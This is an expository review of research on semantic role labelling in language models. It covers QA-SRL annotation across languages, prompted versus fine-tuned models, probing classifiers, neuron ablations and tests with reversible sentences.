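Davidov, Slobodkin and colleagues compared prompted models with small fine-tuned ones in *Effective QA-driven Annotation of Predicate-Argument Relations Across Languages*, the 2026 paper that took QA-SRL beyond English. They had no training data in Hebrew, Russian or French, so they made some with the help of the 2024 English parser. Their pipeline has four steps, illustrated here with a French sentence about someone who abstained from a vote:

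1. A translation program turns the sentence into English: "Finally, I abstained from voting for a number of reasons."
2. The English parser writes question-answer pairs, such as "Why did someone abstain from something?" with the answer "for a number of reasons".
3. An alignment program links the English words to the French ones. It matches "abstained" with "abstenue", and the answer with "pour un certain nombre de raisons".
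4. A language model translates the question into French, under instructions to use the verb from the original sentence.

The instruction in the last step keeps the verb from changing when the question is translated back into Hebrew. In one Hebrew sentence, a speaker tells the children of Israel to go to Jerusalem, using a verb for travelling by vehicle. When the researchers translated the English question back without the instruction, the Hebrew question used the verb for walking, so it was no longer about the verb in the original sentence. The answer also changed, from "children" to "sons". The third step prevents the answer from changing by taking it from the original text.

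The pipeline produced between 80,000 and 102,000 question-answer pairs per language for fine-tuning. To make the test sets, annotators corrected its output on far fewer sentences, fixing or deleting wrong pairs and adding missing ones. The test sets cover 342 predicates in Hebrew, 603 in Russian and 288 in French. Measured against the corrected versions, the pipeline's output had an unlabelled F1 of 79.0 in Hebrew, 78.1 in Russian and 87.0 in French. Davidov and colleagues traced most of the errors to the English parser. The alignment program had matched the wrong word for only four of the 161 predicates they checked.

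Building the test this way probably favours the fine-tuned models. An annotator correcting errors has little reason to reword an acceptable question, so many reference questions keep the pipeline's phrasing. The fine-tuned models learned their phrasing from the same pipeline.

The large prompted models, with hundreds of billions of weights, were OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick. The small models, with seven or eight billion weights each, were Meta's multilingual LLaMA-3-8B and a specialist model for each language: DictaLM for Hebrew, SambaLingo for Russian and Claire for French. The researchers tested each small model with a prompt and again after fine-tuning. The labelled scores below use the embedding test to match questions.

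| Model | Hebrew, unlabelled | Hebrew, labelled | Russian, unlabelled | Russian, labelled | French, unlabelled | French, labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 66.3 | 38.3 | 67.9 | 47.0 | 63.2 | 41.8 |
| LLaMA-4-Maverick, prompted | 61.6 | 38.8 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 52.6 | 30.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, prompted | 43.3 | 20.4 | 51.8 | 36.5 | 47.8 | 26.7 |
| LLaMA-3-8B, fine-tuned | 56.5 | 42.7 | 61.7 | 53.1 | 60.5 | 42.6 |
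| Specialist model, prompted | 51.6 | 31.9 | 42.3 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 16.4 |
| Specialist model, fine-tuned | 63.0 | 51.7 | 65.7 | 58.1 | 65.9 | 57.2 |

GPT-4o found arguments about as well as the fine-tuned models, scoring two to three points higher in Hebrew and Russian and about three points lower in French. Davidov and colleagues tested whether such differences could be due to chance by recalculating the scores on 10,000 random samples of the test predicates. These unlabelled differences were not statistically significant in any language (p between 0.08 and 0.17). The labelled differences were significant in all three (p < 0.001), with the fine-tuned models ahead by 11 to 15 points.

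The two scores also show how often a model asked an acceptable question once it had found the right answer. Both F1 scores have the same denominator, so it cancels out:

labelled F1 / unlabelled F1 = answers matched with a matching question / answers matched.

For GPT-4o this share is 58% in Hebrew, 69% in Russian and 66% in French. For the fine-tuned specialist models it is 82%, 88% and 87%.

### Wrong roles or unfamiliar wording

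GPT-4o may have found the right phrases without working out their roles, or it may have understood the roles but worded its questions differently from the reference. The published results cannot fully separate these explanations, but several details suggest that wording accounts for a large part of the gap.

A manual check of 50 rejected Hebrew questions found that half were acceptable and only a fifth asked about the wrong role. If half of every model's rejected questions were acceptable, the Hebrew labelled scores would rise to about 52 for GPT-4o and 57 for the fine-tuned specialist, shrinking the gap from 13 points to five. This calculation is rough because the researchers did not report the check's results separately for each model. The acceptable share may well have been higher for GPT-4o, since it had not learned the pipeline's phrasing.

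The prompt also explained the format poorly. It asked for all the questions that use the marked verb and have answers in the sentence, but it did not explain the seven slots or the placeholders "someone" and "something". One of the two worked examples for verbs uses a sentence about people who "held high and important positions in politics, administration, and business". Its questions are "Who held?" and "Where did someone hold positions?" A trained QA-SRL annotator would write "Who held something?" and would also ask "What did someone hold?" A model that followed the example closely would therefore not ask about the verb's object and would word its other questions unusually.

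Zhang and colleagues tested how the number of worked examples in the prompt affects models' performance in English. They gave the models 3,782 marked verbs from their reference summaries and measured unlabelled F1.

| Worked examples | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-70B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 41.5 | 32.1 | 24.6 |
| 1 | 71.0 | 66.1 | 47.7 |
| 3 | 76.7 | 72.7 | 57.2 |
| 5 | 78.2 | 74.6 | 60.8 |

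A single example raised GPT-4o's score by almost 30 points, from 41.5. One example can show a model what the questions and answers should look like, but it can't teach the model who did what to whom in thousands of other sentences. The score without examples is therefore weak evidence of how well the model grasps roles. Fine-tuned parsers still did best, as Zhang and colleagues expected, because their training data had the same style as the references. Zhang and colleagues did not use the labelled measure because the crowd workers had written their questions without the template, so the experiment can't show whether examples would close the gap in labelled scores.

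The large models in both experiments, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) and Meta's LLaMA-4-Maverick (2025), are also old, and much stronger models have followed. Newer models may have narrowed or closed the 11-to-15-point gap, but a search of a major preprint archive for papers since June 2025 found no QA-SRL scores for prompted models of the current generation.

### Prompting for PropBank labels and proto-role properties

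Researchers have also prompted models to produce the kinds of annotation that QA-SRL was meant to replace. *Adjudicating LLMs as PropBank Annotators* (Bonn, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-4 on 35 new sentences with seven verbs such as "break", "pour" and "smell". A sentence counted as correct if the model gave the right numbered labels to the right participants, ignoring adjuncts and exact phrase boundaries. GPT-4 got 34.3% of the sentences right without examples, 42.9% with three examples, and 48.6% when the prompt also listed the verb's roles.

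GPT-4's success depended heavily on the type of sentence. With the roles listed, it was right on 12 of 14 sentences that had both a subject and an object, such as "the doctor wrote a letter". It was right on only 5 of the 21 others, which included sentences such as "the chair broke", where the subject is the thing affected.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Also Do Well!*, show how much fine-tuning can change such results. They gave Llama-3-8B a marked predicate, the descriptions of its roles from PropBank's lexicon, and up to three chances to correct its own output. On a standard English test set, the model's F1 was 18.9 with its original weights and 88.1 after fine-tuning, with everything else the same. The fine-tuned model did about as well as the best earlier parsers.

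Prompted models can score much higher than 18.9 on PropBank labels. In an earlier experiment that Li and colleagues cite, ChatGPT reached 82.8 on the same test set without fine-tuning, using a prompt that included annotated sentences similar to the one it had to label. ChatGPT was a different and larger model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the examples.

Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin (2025), in *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis*, broke the task into steps to see where prompted models go wrong. They gave GPT-4o no worked examples. When it had to find the predicate, choose its sense, find the arguments and label them, it got less than 25% of the arguments completely right. When the prompt supplied everything except the labels, including a description of each role, it labelled 93.6% of 44,609 core arguments correctly. Most of the failures in the full task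 therefore came before the labelling step.

Even in the labelling step, accuracy depended on how many arguments each prompt asked about. The 93.6% came from prompts that asked about all of a verb's arguments together. When Spaulding and colleagues asked about one argument at a time, accuracy fell to 87.9% overall, and from 95.0% to 78.9% for the agent-like role, Arg0. They suggest that seeing all the arguments may keep the model from giving two of them the same role.

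They also asked about the properties in Dowty's theory of proto-roles, such as whether a participant acted deliberately or changed state. On the properties that applied to the argument, GPT-4o's F1 against the human judgements was 81.1. OLMo 2, an open model with seven billion weights, scored 81.9.

GPT-4o's answers about properties fitted its role labels in the way Dowty's theory predicts. It gave the label Arg0 to 90.5% of the participants it judged to have instigated the event, and Arg1 to 79.2% of those it judged to have changed possession. However, the model wrote the labels and the properties in the same response, so the consistency may partly come from matching one answer to the other.

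### What a prompted answer measures

All these experiments face the objection that a low score can't show that a model doesn't know the roles, because answering a prompt correctly takes other knowledge too. To label a sentence for PropBank, a model has to know what "Arg2" means for the verb, where PropBank draws the boundaries of a phrase, and how to lay out its answer, as well as who did what. Bonn and colleagues call this a metalinguistic task, meaning that the model must describe language as well as use it. A model might use the verb "break" correctly in everything it writes and still fail to label the verb's arguments correctly.

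Some of the errors support this objection. Given no examples, GPT-4 correctly labelled "the fine floss" as Arg1 in a clause about floss that breaks easily. After Bonn and colleagues added three examples with the verb "hike", it changed the label to Arg0, possibly because most of the examples had an Arg0 as their subject. Spaulding and colleagues found that changing the prompt could also correct an error. In a sentence about wineskins, "They would break, the wine would spill out", GPT-4o labelled "they" as the agent, but gave the correct label when the prompt also asked about properties. In both cases, only the prompt changed, not the sentence. However, adding the questions about properties lowered GPT-4o's overall accuracy.

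QA-SRL removes the part of the extra burden that comes from labels. "Who broke something?" is ordinary English, so if a model writes it for the wrong participant, the mistake can't be blamed on not knowing a label. But QA-SRL has conventions of its own, such as the placeholders and the rule that each question should cover a single role, and the models in the cross-lingual study had to infer them from a few flawed examples.

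Another reply is that researchers can keep the prompt the same and compare sentences. Bonn and colleagues used the same instructions for "the doctor wrote a letter" and "the chair broke", so misunderstanding the instructions would not by itself explain why GPT-4 did so much better on the first type. But the sample is small, and a model that had learned only to call the subject Arg0 would also do well on the first type and badly on the second. The "hike" examples may have encouraged this habit.

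High scores are easier to interpret, though they need checking for shortcuts. It would be hard to label 93.6% of 44,609 arguments correctly without any information about roles, but a rule based on word order would get many of them right. In a sample of 100 of GPT-4o's errors on another dataset, 40 were missed patient-like arguments, and half of these were subjects, where such a rule would fail. GPT-4o may also have seen the labelled sentences during training. Spaulding and colleagues could rule this out only for models whose developers had published the training data.

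To test whether the prompt is lowering a model's score, researchers can add examples, supply some of the steps, or reword the instructions, and see whether the score rises. But they cannot rule out a better prompt, however many they try. Some experimenters, such as Griffiths and Musolesi, therefore give the model a role question and train a probe to find the answer, so the model does not have to follow an instruction.

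## Testing frozen language models with QA-SRL questions

A probe learns from thousands of correct answers, so its score reflects its own training as well as the language model's. Much of the effort in a probing experiment therefore goes into comparisons that separate the two influences.

### What a probe does

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, sets out the method formally. Let f be the model and f_l(x) its activations at layer l for the text x. A probe is a classifier

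g : f_l(x) ↦ ẑ,

where ẑ is a guess at some property z of the text, such as the role of a phrase. The experimenter

1. collects texts for which the right value of z is known,
2. runs the frozen model over each text and stores the activations of one or more layers,
3. trains g on most of the texts, changing the weights of g and leaving f alone,
4. scores g on the remaining texts.

A probe's score, such as the 87.8 in Belinkov's hypothetical example, means little without a comparison. It can be compared with the score from always guessing the most common answer, the score of a probe that gets only the words without their context, or the score of the same probe on an untrained model, which has the same architecture but random weights. The untrained model is a tougher comparison than one might expect, because even random weights mix information from neighbouring words, and a probe can learn to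 use the mixture. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that a comparison with guessing confuses what the model computes with what was already in its input, and that only the pre-trained model's lead over untrained copies counts.

A probe can also score well by learning the task itself instead of relying on what the language model encodes. To detect this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, propose a control task with randomly assigned labels, which a probe can learn only by memorising. The gap between the real score and the control score is the probe's selectivity. In their tests on parts of speech, linear probes, which only weight and add up the activations, were more selective than larger probes of similar accuracy. Belinkov notes that control tasks suit properties of single words, but that it is less clear how to apply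 them to properties of whole sentences.

### Probing for role labels

Researchers probed language models for PropBank roles well before they tried QA-SRL questions. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) gave a probe the model's activations for two spans, such as "eat" and "strawberry ice cream", and trained it to choose the label Arg1. They called this edge probing because it treats a role as a link, or edge, between two spans. The probe combined the activations within each span into one list of numbers and fed both lists to a small two-layer network. It had no access to the other words, so any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to come from those activations.

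They tested four models of the time and trained a second probe on only each model's word representations before context had affected them. The table shows role-label F1 scores for three of the four, with BERT in two sizes.

| Model | Words only | With context | Gain on core roles | Gain on other roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo | 74.1 | 90.1 | 19.0 | 8.8 |
| GPT | 67.7 | 89.7 | 26.9 | 10.2 |
| BERT-base | 75.4 | 91.3 | 18.7 | 9.5 |
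| BERT-large | 76.5 | 92.3 | 18.3 | 10.0 |

BERT's probes reached an F1 of about 75 from the words alone, probably because many phrases indicate their role without context ("on Thursday" is nearly always a time). Context helped most with core roles, which are closely tied to grammar, and half as much with other roles such as purpose and cause.

To find where ELMo's gain came from, Tenney and colleagues replaced its weights above the word level with random ones, and the probe still beat the words-only version. Averaged over all their tasks, the trained weights accounted for a little over 70% of the gain, so an untrained network could account for up to 30%. They also gave the words-only probe the two words on either side of each word. It then reached 80 to 90% of ELMo's performance on core roles, so most of the information it needed for those roles was in nearby words.

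Role information also usually appears at a particular depth in the network. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, trained probes on successively more of BERT's layers and found that parts of speech became decodable first, then grammatical structure, then semantic roles, and then which phrases refer to the same thing. The order could differ for individual sentences. For "he smoked toronto in the playoffs", the probes first classed Toronto as a city, then reclassified it as an organisation, the sports team, after identifying it as the one getting smoked.

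An edge probe must name the role of a given argument, whereas with QA-SRL the probe can receive the role as a question and must then find the argument.

### A probe that answers role questions

Griffiths and Musolesi built such a probe in May 2026 to find out how much a model learns about roles from pre-training alone. They pre-trained four transformers, the standard design for language models, from scratch on about 103 million tokens of Wikipedia text (a token is a word or a piece of one). A transformer is a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer, which passes information between words, and a feed-forward layer, which processes each word separately. Tiny has two blocks with a total of 0.4 million weights, Small has four with 3.2 million, Base has six with 18.9 million, and Medium has eight with 56.7 million.

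Griffiths and Musolesi took their questions from the 2015 QA-SRL data. The freely available part, hosted on Hugging Face, covers only the Wikipedia sentences and has 6,414 question-answer pairs for training and 2,183 for validation. They cite incomplete annotation as a limitation, but the 72.4% recall they give for the 2015 data is the figure FitzGerald and colleagues reported for their own 2018 corpus. The error has little effect on the results, because questions missing from the data can't lower a model's score on the questions it was asked.

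The input to the model is the question, a separator token and the sentence, as in "Who sold something?", separator, "Jerry sold a car to Chuck for $1000". The model computes a list of activations hᵢ for each token i, and two linear layers turn each list into two numbers:

startᵢ = w_s · hᵢ + b_s

endᵢ = w_e · hᵢ + b_e

The first scores the token as the beginning of the answer and the second as its end. Training adjusts the weights w and b so that the scores peak at the answer's first and last tokens. Here both should peak at "Jerry". If the question changes to "Who did someone sell something to?", both should peak at "Chuck", although the sentence is the same. The question therefore has to affect the activations of the words in the sentence. This is possible because the question comes before the sentence and these models process text from left to right.

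Left-to-right processing also makes some sentences harder. In "A car was sold by Jerry", the activations for "A car" can't reflect the later "was sold", so the probe has to score the car as a possible seller before the passive appears. It can still get the answer right by giving "Jerry" a higher score later.

Griffiths and Musolesi compared three conditions, scoring each by token F1:

- random: the blocks have random weights, as they do before pre-training
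- frozen: the blocks keep their pre-trained weights while the probe learns
- fine-tuned: the whole pre-trained model learns along with the two linear layers

The frozen models scored 12 to 19 points higher than the random ones. To express this as a share of what full training could achieve, the emergence score divides it by the distance from random to fine-tuned:

emergence = (F1 frozen − F1 random) / (F1 fine-tuned − F1 random).

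A score of 0 would mean that pre-training did not help the probe, and a score of 1 would mean that the frozen model did as well as the fine-tuned one. Tiny scored 0.60 and Medium 0.47.

The arithmetic shows why the larger model has the lower score. Medium's fine-tuned F1 was 65.8. If its gain from pre-training was 19 points, the top of the range, then the random model scored about 25 and the frozen one about 44:

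(44.4 − 25.4) / (65.8 − 25.4) = 19 / 40.4 = 0.47.

If Tiny's gain was 12 points, the bottom of the range, its score means that the fine-tuned model was only 20 points ahead of the random one:

12 / 20 = 0.60.

On these figures, Medium gained more than Tiny from pre-training, but its advantage from fine-tuning was proportionally larger, so its ratio is lower. Fine-tuning can't improve a model with as few weights as Tiny very much, so Tiny's score of 0.60 doesn't mean that its activations hold more information about roles than Medium's.

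### The weights that were not frozen

Before the first block, a transformer looks up each token's embedding, a list of numbers that is the same in every sentence. In the frozen condition, Griffiths and Musolesi kept the blocks fixed but continued to train the embeddings. This makes a large difference in small models, because the embedding table covers the whole vocabulary. In Tiny, it accounts for about 4.0 million of the 4.4 million weights, so roughly nine-tenths of the "frozen" model was still being trained.

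*Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) reports that two-layer transformers with random, fixed internal weights solved all four of its algorithmic tasks perfectly once their embeddings and output layer were trained. One task was modular addition, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. The result shows that training a network's input can elicit abilities from untrained blocks, but it is only suggestive for role questions, which are far less tidy than these tasks.

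In the QA-SRL experiment, training could, for example, have changed the embedding of "who" until the fixed blocks produced activations that made the answer easy to find. Pre-trained blocks may respond to such changes more usefully than random ones. If so, the gain of 12 to 19 points would still be a benefit of pre-training, but part of it would come from how well training could adapt the blocks' activations to the task, rather than from role information they already contained.

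Griffiths and Musolesi ran a stricter test to check this. They fixed all the embeddings except the separator's, which the model needs to distinguish the question from the sentence, and repeated the comparison five times with different random starting points.

| Model | Pre-trained F1 | Random F1 | Difference | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 23.9 | 24.4 | −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Small | 27.9 | 27.4 | +0.5 | 0.59 |
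| Base | 30.5 | 27.8 | +2.7 | 0.004 |
| Medium | 31.6 | 28.0 | +3.6 | 0.002 |

The gain almost disappears. Tiny and Small do no better than untrained models, while Base and Medium do slightly but reliably better. Medium would get 28.0 of its 31.6 points without pre-training.

Griffiths and Musolesi accept that their original frozen condition mixed information in the blocks with adaptation of the embeddings. They attribute the null result for the two smallest models to a bottleneck, since everything about the new task had to pass through a single trainable token and only two or four blocks. This explanation is reasonable. Nothing in pre-training on Wikipedia prepared the models for a question followed by a separator, so the stricter test may underestimate what the blocks contain. But the evidence for role information in Tiny and Small then depends on another experiment, which probed the layers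 one at a time.

### Probing one layer at a time

In this experiment, Griffiths and Musolesi adapted only the probe to the task and left the pre-trained models unchanged. The probes reached between 10% and 26% token F1, depending on the layer and the model. Griffiths and Musolesi took this as confirmation that pre-training alone gives the models information about who did what to whom, even at the smallest scale.

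They do not report the same probes on untrained models, so we cannot tell how much of the 10 to 26% came from pre-training. The closest available figures are for the random models in the separator test. The table compares these with results from each model's best single layer at the last checkpoint (saved copy) of pre-training.

| Model | Best layer, pre-trained | Random blocks, trained separator |
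|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 17.2 | 24.4 |
| Small | 22.5 | 27.4 |
| Base | 26.3 | 27.8 |
| Medium | 30.8 | 28.0 |

Three of the four pre-trained models scored below the random ones. This shows that a network that has learned nothing from text can reach an F1 in the twenties. It doesn't show that the models learned nothing from pre-training, because the comparison is unfair to the per-layer probes, which had no trained separator.

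Some of the evidence favours Griffiths and Musolesi. Probes on the blocks scored about 10 points higher than probes on the embeddings, so the answers did not come from the words alone. But the random version of ELMo also beat its words-only comparison, so untrained blocks might show some of the same advantage. Medium's probe was still improving when pre-training stopped, but scores generally levelled off within the first 10 to 20 passes through the training data. Probing each model before the first pass would show how much of that score it had without training.

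The same method gave higher scores on two older, larger models from OpenAI. The best layer reached 31.2% in GPT-2 Small, which has 124 million weights, and 35.1% in GPT-2 Medium, which has 355 million. These were the eleventh of 12 layers and the seventeenth of 24. In Pythia, a family of models from the research group EleutherAI, the best layers were 17%, 33% and 42% of the way through the network for the three sizes tested. Role information was easiest to read late in GPT-2 but in the first half of Pythia, so it is hard to name a typical place for it in models of this kind.

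### Switching off neurons

Griffiths and Musolesi also looked for individual neurons in the feed-forward layers that respond to particular roles. QA-SRL has no role labels, so they ran a parser trained on PropBank-style annotation over the sentences. If at least half of a QA-SRL answer overlapped with an argument the parser had found, the answer took that argument's label, and otherwise it counted as unknown. The paper's "agent neurons" are therefore neurons that respond to what the parser labels Arg0. The parser has an F1 of 86.5 on a standard test, and its training annotation leaves out most implicit arguments.

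To find the neurons, they used principal component analysis, which looks for groups of neurons whose activations rise and fall together. They kept the components that differed most clearly between roles and took the five neurons that contributed most to each, up to 20 per layer. Neurons linked to the same role were more correlated on average (0.24) than neurons linked to different roles (0.10). Some of that difference may come from the selection method, since neurons that contribute heavily to the same component tend to vary together.

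To test whether the neurons matter, the study set their weights to zero in the pre-trained model (an ablation), fine-tuned the model on QA-SRL, and measured how well it answered questions about the corresponding role. If the agent neurons are necessary for learning about agents, the score on agent questions should fall.

| Model | Agent F1 after ablation | Change | Time F1 after ablation | Change |
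|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 0.0% | −2.9 | 2.4% | −2.4 |
| Small | 11.5% | −1.9 | 9.8% | −4.9 |
| Base | 14.4% | +1.9 | 22.0% | −2.4 |
| Medium | 24.0% | +14.4 | 7.3% | −4.9 |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that time neurons matter at every model size, because removing them always lowers the time score. They also conclude that agent neurons matter in the small models but interfere in the large ones, where removing them helps.

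The ablation results call for caution because the test seems to have had only 500 examples. All the overall scores are multiples of 0.2%, or 1/500, as they would be if each of 500 examples counted as simply right or wrong. According to the paper, agents make up 20.8% of the validation examples and times 8.2%, which would be exactly 104 and 41 examples out of 500. To the nearest tenth of a percent, every agent figure in the table is a whole number of examples out of 104 (2.9% is 3/104 and 24.0% is 25/104), and every time figure is a whole number out of 41 (2.4% is 1/41 and 22.0% is 9/41).

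The paper does not give these counts, so they are inferred from its tables, but they fit them completely. With these counts, the table's results convert to the following numbers of correct answers.

| Model | Agent questions right, of 104 | Time questions right, of 41 |
|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 3 before, 0 after | 2 before, 1 after |
| Small | 14 before, 12 after | 6 before, 4 after |
| Base | 13 before, 15 after | 10 before, 9 after |
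| Medium | 10 before, 25 after | 5 before, 3 after |

On this reading, the "consistent" effect of the time neurons is a loss of one or two answers per model. Each figure comes from a single training run, and a second run from a different random starting point could easily change one or two answers. All four changes go in the same direction, which is mildly suggestive, but this would happen by chance one time in eight. The agent results for Tiny, Small and Base are changes of two or three answers. For location and manner, the models never got more than one answer right, so we can't conclude anything about those neurons from the finding that they have little or no effect.

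Only Medium's 15 extra agent answers look too many to dismiss in this way, but the overall scores give a different reason to doubt them. Before ablation, Medium answered 27 of the 500 questions correctly, while the smaller Base answered 38. Removing the neurons for any role raised Medium's total, by 29 answers for agent, 23 for manner, six for location and five for time. Only one of the 23 extra answers after removing the manner neurons was about manner. Griffiths and Musolesi explain such gains as interference between roles in larger models. A simpler explanation is that the one run without ablation went badly, so almost any other run would have looked better.

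Those 27 correct answers, 5.4% of the total, are also hard to reconcile with the token F1 of 65.8 that Medium reached after fine-tuning in the main experiment. Right-or-wrong scoring is stricter than token F1, which could explain some of the gap but is unlikely to explain all 60 points. The models in the ablation experiment were therefore probably much less well trained on the task.

### Repeating the ablations on GPT-2 and Pythia

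The replications provide stronger evidence because Griffiths and Musolesi ran each of them five times and added a control that removed randomly chosen neurons. They also changed the procedure: they trained only the probe on the frozen model, set the selected neurons to zero, and tested again without further training. This measures whether the trained probe relies on the neurons, whereas the earlier version measured whether a model can learn the task without them. The table shows the change in the score for the role, with the standard deviation over five runs.

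| Model | Weights | Role | Role neurons removed | Random neurons removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 70 million | agent | −8.3 ± 1.3 | −0.4 ± 0.8 |
| Pythia | 160 million | agent | −1.5 ± 1.1 | +0.2 ± 0.5 |
| Pythia | 410 million | agent | +0.5 ± 1.5 | +0.1 ± 0.6 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | agent | −9.4 ± 2.1 | +0.1 ± 0.8 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | agent | −0.8 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
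| Pythia | 410 million | time | −1.2 ± 0.9 | +0.2 ± 0.3 |
| GPT-2 Small | 124 million | time | −0.5 ± 0.7 | 0.0 ± 0.5 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | time | −3.9 ± 1.6 | +0.4 ± 0.6 |

In the smallest model of each family, removing the agent neurons lowered performance by eight or nine points, while removing random neurons had almost no effect. This is the best evidence in the paper that particular neurons matter for a role. The control could be stricter, because the selection method may favour neurons with unusually variable activations, and removing those might do more damage than removing random ones, whatever their role. Testing the agent questions after removing the time neurons would help to rule this out.

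The replications support only part of the account of the larger models. The effect of the agent neurons shrinks with model size in both families, but it does not reverse, since +0.5 with a standard deviation of 1.5 is indistinguishable from zero. The data support Griffiths and Musolesi when they describe a fading effect, but not when they describe a replication of the sign reversal. The time neurons had no clear effect in GPT-2 Small, so their importance "across all scales" was not replicated either.

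The effect also does not fade at the same size in all models. It was strong in GPT-2 Small at 124 million weights and nearly gone in Pythia at 160 million, while among the Wikipedia models it changed sign somewhere between 3 and 19 million. It may fade partly because at most 20 neurons are removed per layer, which is a smaller share of a wider layer. The role could then depend just as much on specific neurons in a large model, but more of those neurons would be left in place.

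Griffiths and Musolesi argue instead that larger models spread role information more widely. They switched off each attention and feed-forward layer in turn and counted how many it took to account for 80% of the total effect on agent questions. The number rose from 2.3 of 4 layers in Tiny to 7.3 of 16 in Medium and 21.3 of 48 in GPT-2 Medium, but as a share of the layers it fell from 58% to 46% and then 44%. The count rises because larger models have more layers, and relative to their size the effect is slightly more concentrated.

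Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025), in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*, also found concentration, with a different method, in Pythia models of up to a billion weights and a LLaMA model of similar size. They compared pairs of prompts such as "The courier delivered the package to the", which calls for a goal ("office"), and "The courier delivered the package with the", which calls for an instrument ("truck"). They estimated how much each connection inside the model contributed to the right continuation. For each of four roles in the billion-weight Pythia, 20 attention heads and feed-forward layers accounted for 90 to 92% of the effect, and these components were largely different from role to role.

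The two studies are not directly comparable. Aljaafari and colleagues kept only the 200 strongest connections before measuring, which favours a compact result. They also kept only prompts that the model had completed correctly. In their prompts, the preposition reveals much of the answer, whereas the argument that answers a QA-SRL question may be anywhere in the sentence.

Griffiths and Musolesi searched for role-selective neurons only in the feed-forward layers, so they may have missed role information elsewhere in the network. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, found little role information in the hidden units of four frozen models but clear signs of it in some attention heads.

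## What a QA-SRL score shows about what a model represents

When a probe answers role questions well, it is natural to conclude that the language model represents who did what to whom. The conclusion holds only if three things are true:

- Finding the answers requires working out the roles.
- The probe finds the roles in the model's activations and does not work them out itself.
- The model uses the information that the probe finds.

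The last condition is unnecessary if the claim is only that role information is decodable, meaning that a probe can recover it. But people who say that a model represents roles usually mean that this information affects what the model does.

### Answering without working out the roles

If "Chuck bought a car on Thursday" is shuffled into "Thursday a bought on car Chuck", a reader can still answer "Who bought something?", "What did someone buy?" and "When did someone buy something?", because the words include only one person, one thing that people buy and one day. A "when" question needs a time as its answer and a "who" question needs a person, so if a sentence mentions only one person, a reader can answer the "who" question without using word order.

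The meanings of the other words help too. *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses* (Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues, 2022) found that grammatical cues to the subject, such as word order, are redundant in most simple clauses across languages. In "The nurse opened the window", a reader can tell who did the opening without using the word order. A probe that learned only that people do things and objects have things done to them would seldom be wrong on text like this.

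Denning and colleagues raise this objection to the earlier probing experiments on role labels, which used natural text. It applies equally to Griffiths and Musolesi, who tested their probes on Wikipedia sentences and did not report separate scores for sentences in which two participants could fill the same role.

Word order offers another shortcut. Suppose a rule answers every "who" question with the person nearest the verb. For the question "Who saved someone?", the rule correctly picks the lawyer in "The lawyer saved the author", because "lawyer" is one word away from "saved" and "author" is two. It also correctly picks the author in "The author saved the lawyer", but it wrongly picks the author in the passive "The author was saved by the lawyer". The rule gets two out of three right without any information about who saved whom, and it gives the same answer to every "who" question about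 a sentence.

Other rules use the question. A word-order rule labels the person before the verb as the saver and the person after it as the one saved. A plausibility rule labels lawyers as savers and authors as the ones saved. The table shows how many of these two questions each rule answers correctly: "Who saved someone?" and "Who did someone save?"

| Sentence | Nearest person | Word order | Plausibility |
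|---|---|---|---|
| The lawyer saved the author | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| The author saved the lawyer | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| The lawyer was saved by the author | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total, out of 8 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The last two rules would look almost perfect on a text of mostly active sentences about helpful lawyers, but none of the rules does better than chance on the full set of four sentences. Reversible sentences like these, whose participants could plausibly swap roles, are the obvious material for testing whether a model gets the roles from the grammar.

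However, four sentences are not enough, because a rule that follows word order and switches the two people whenever "by" appears would answer all eight questions correctly. It would fail on "It was the author who the lawyer saved", which has no "by" but puts the person saved first. A test therefore needs many constructions, and a rule that handled all of them would in effect work out roles from grammar.

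### Experiments with reversible sentences

Denning and colleagues ran two experiments of this kind on BERT, GPT-2 Small, Llama 2 (seven billion weights) and Persimmon (eight billion). They left out models later trained with human feedback because they wanted to know what models learn from word prediction alone.

The first experiment started from 94 sentences such as "The lawyer saved the author". Denning and colleagues recorded each model's activations at the full stop, by which point a left-to-right model has processed the whole sentence. For BERT, they used a special token that stands for the sentence. They then measured the cosine similarity between these activations and those for the passive ("The author was saved by the lawyer") and the reversal ("The author saved the lawyer"). If roles shaped the activations more than grammar did, the original would be closer to the passive, which describes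 the same event, than to the reversal, which has the same grammatical form.

In all four models, the original sentence was closer to its reversal than to its passive. Denning and colleagues estimate that this would happen for 95 to 100% of such sentences in BERT, where the effect was strongest, and for 77 to 91% in Llama 2, where it was weakest. The 117 people who rated the similarity of the same pairs found the passive more similar. They rated it about as similar to the original as a close paraphrase, "The attorney rescued the writer". They rated the reversal about as different from the original as "The attorney was rescued by the writer", which changes the wording, the grammar and the roles.

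Overall similarity can hide role information, because a few units might carry it while hundreds of others respond to grammar and vocabulary. In the second experiment, Denning and colleagues looked for such units. They wrote 1,200 sentences in 12 constructions, including "The man gave the woman the milk", "The milk was given to the woman by the man" and "It was the woman who the man gave the milk to". The woman was the giver in half of the sentences.

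They then trained a linear classifier to decide whether the man and the woman had the same roles in two sentences or opposite ones. They trained it on ten of the constructions and tested it on the other two, repeating this for all 66 ways of choosing the two. A trick that worked only for the training constructions would therefore fail on the test constructions.

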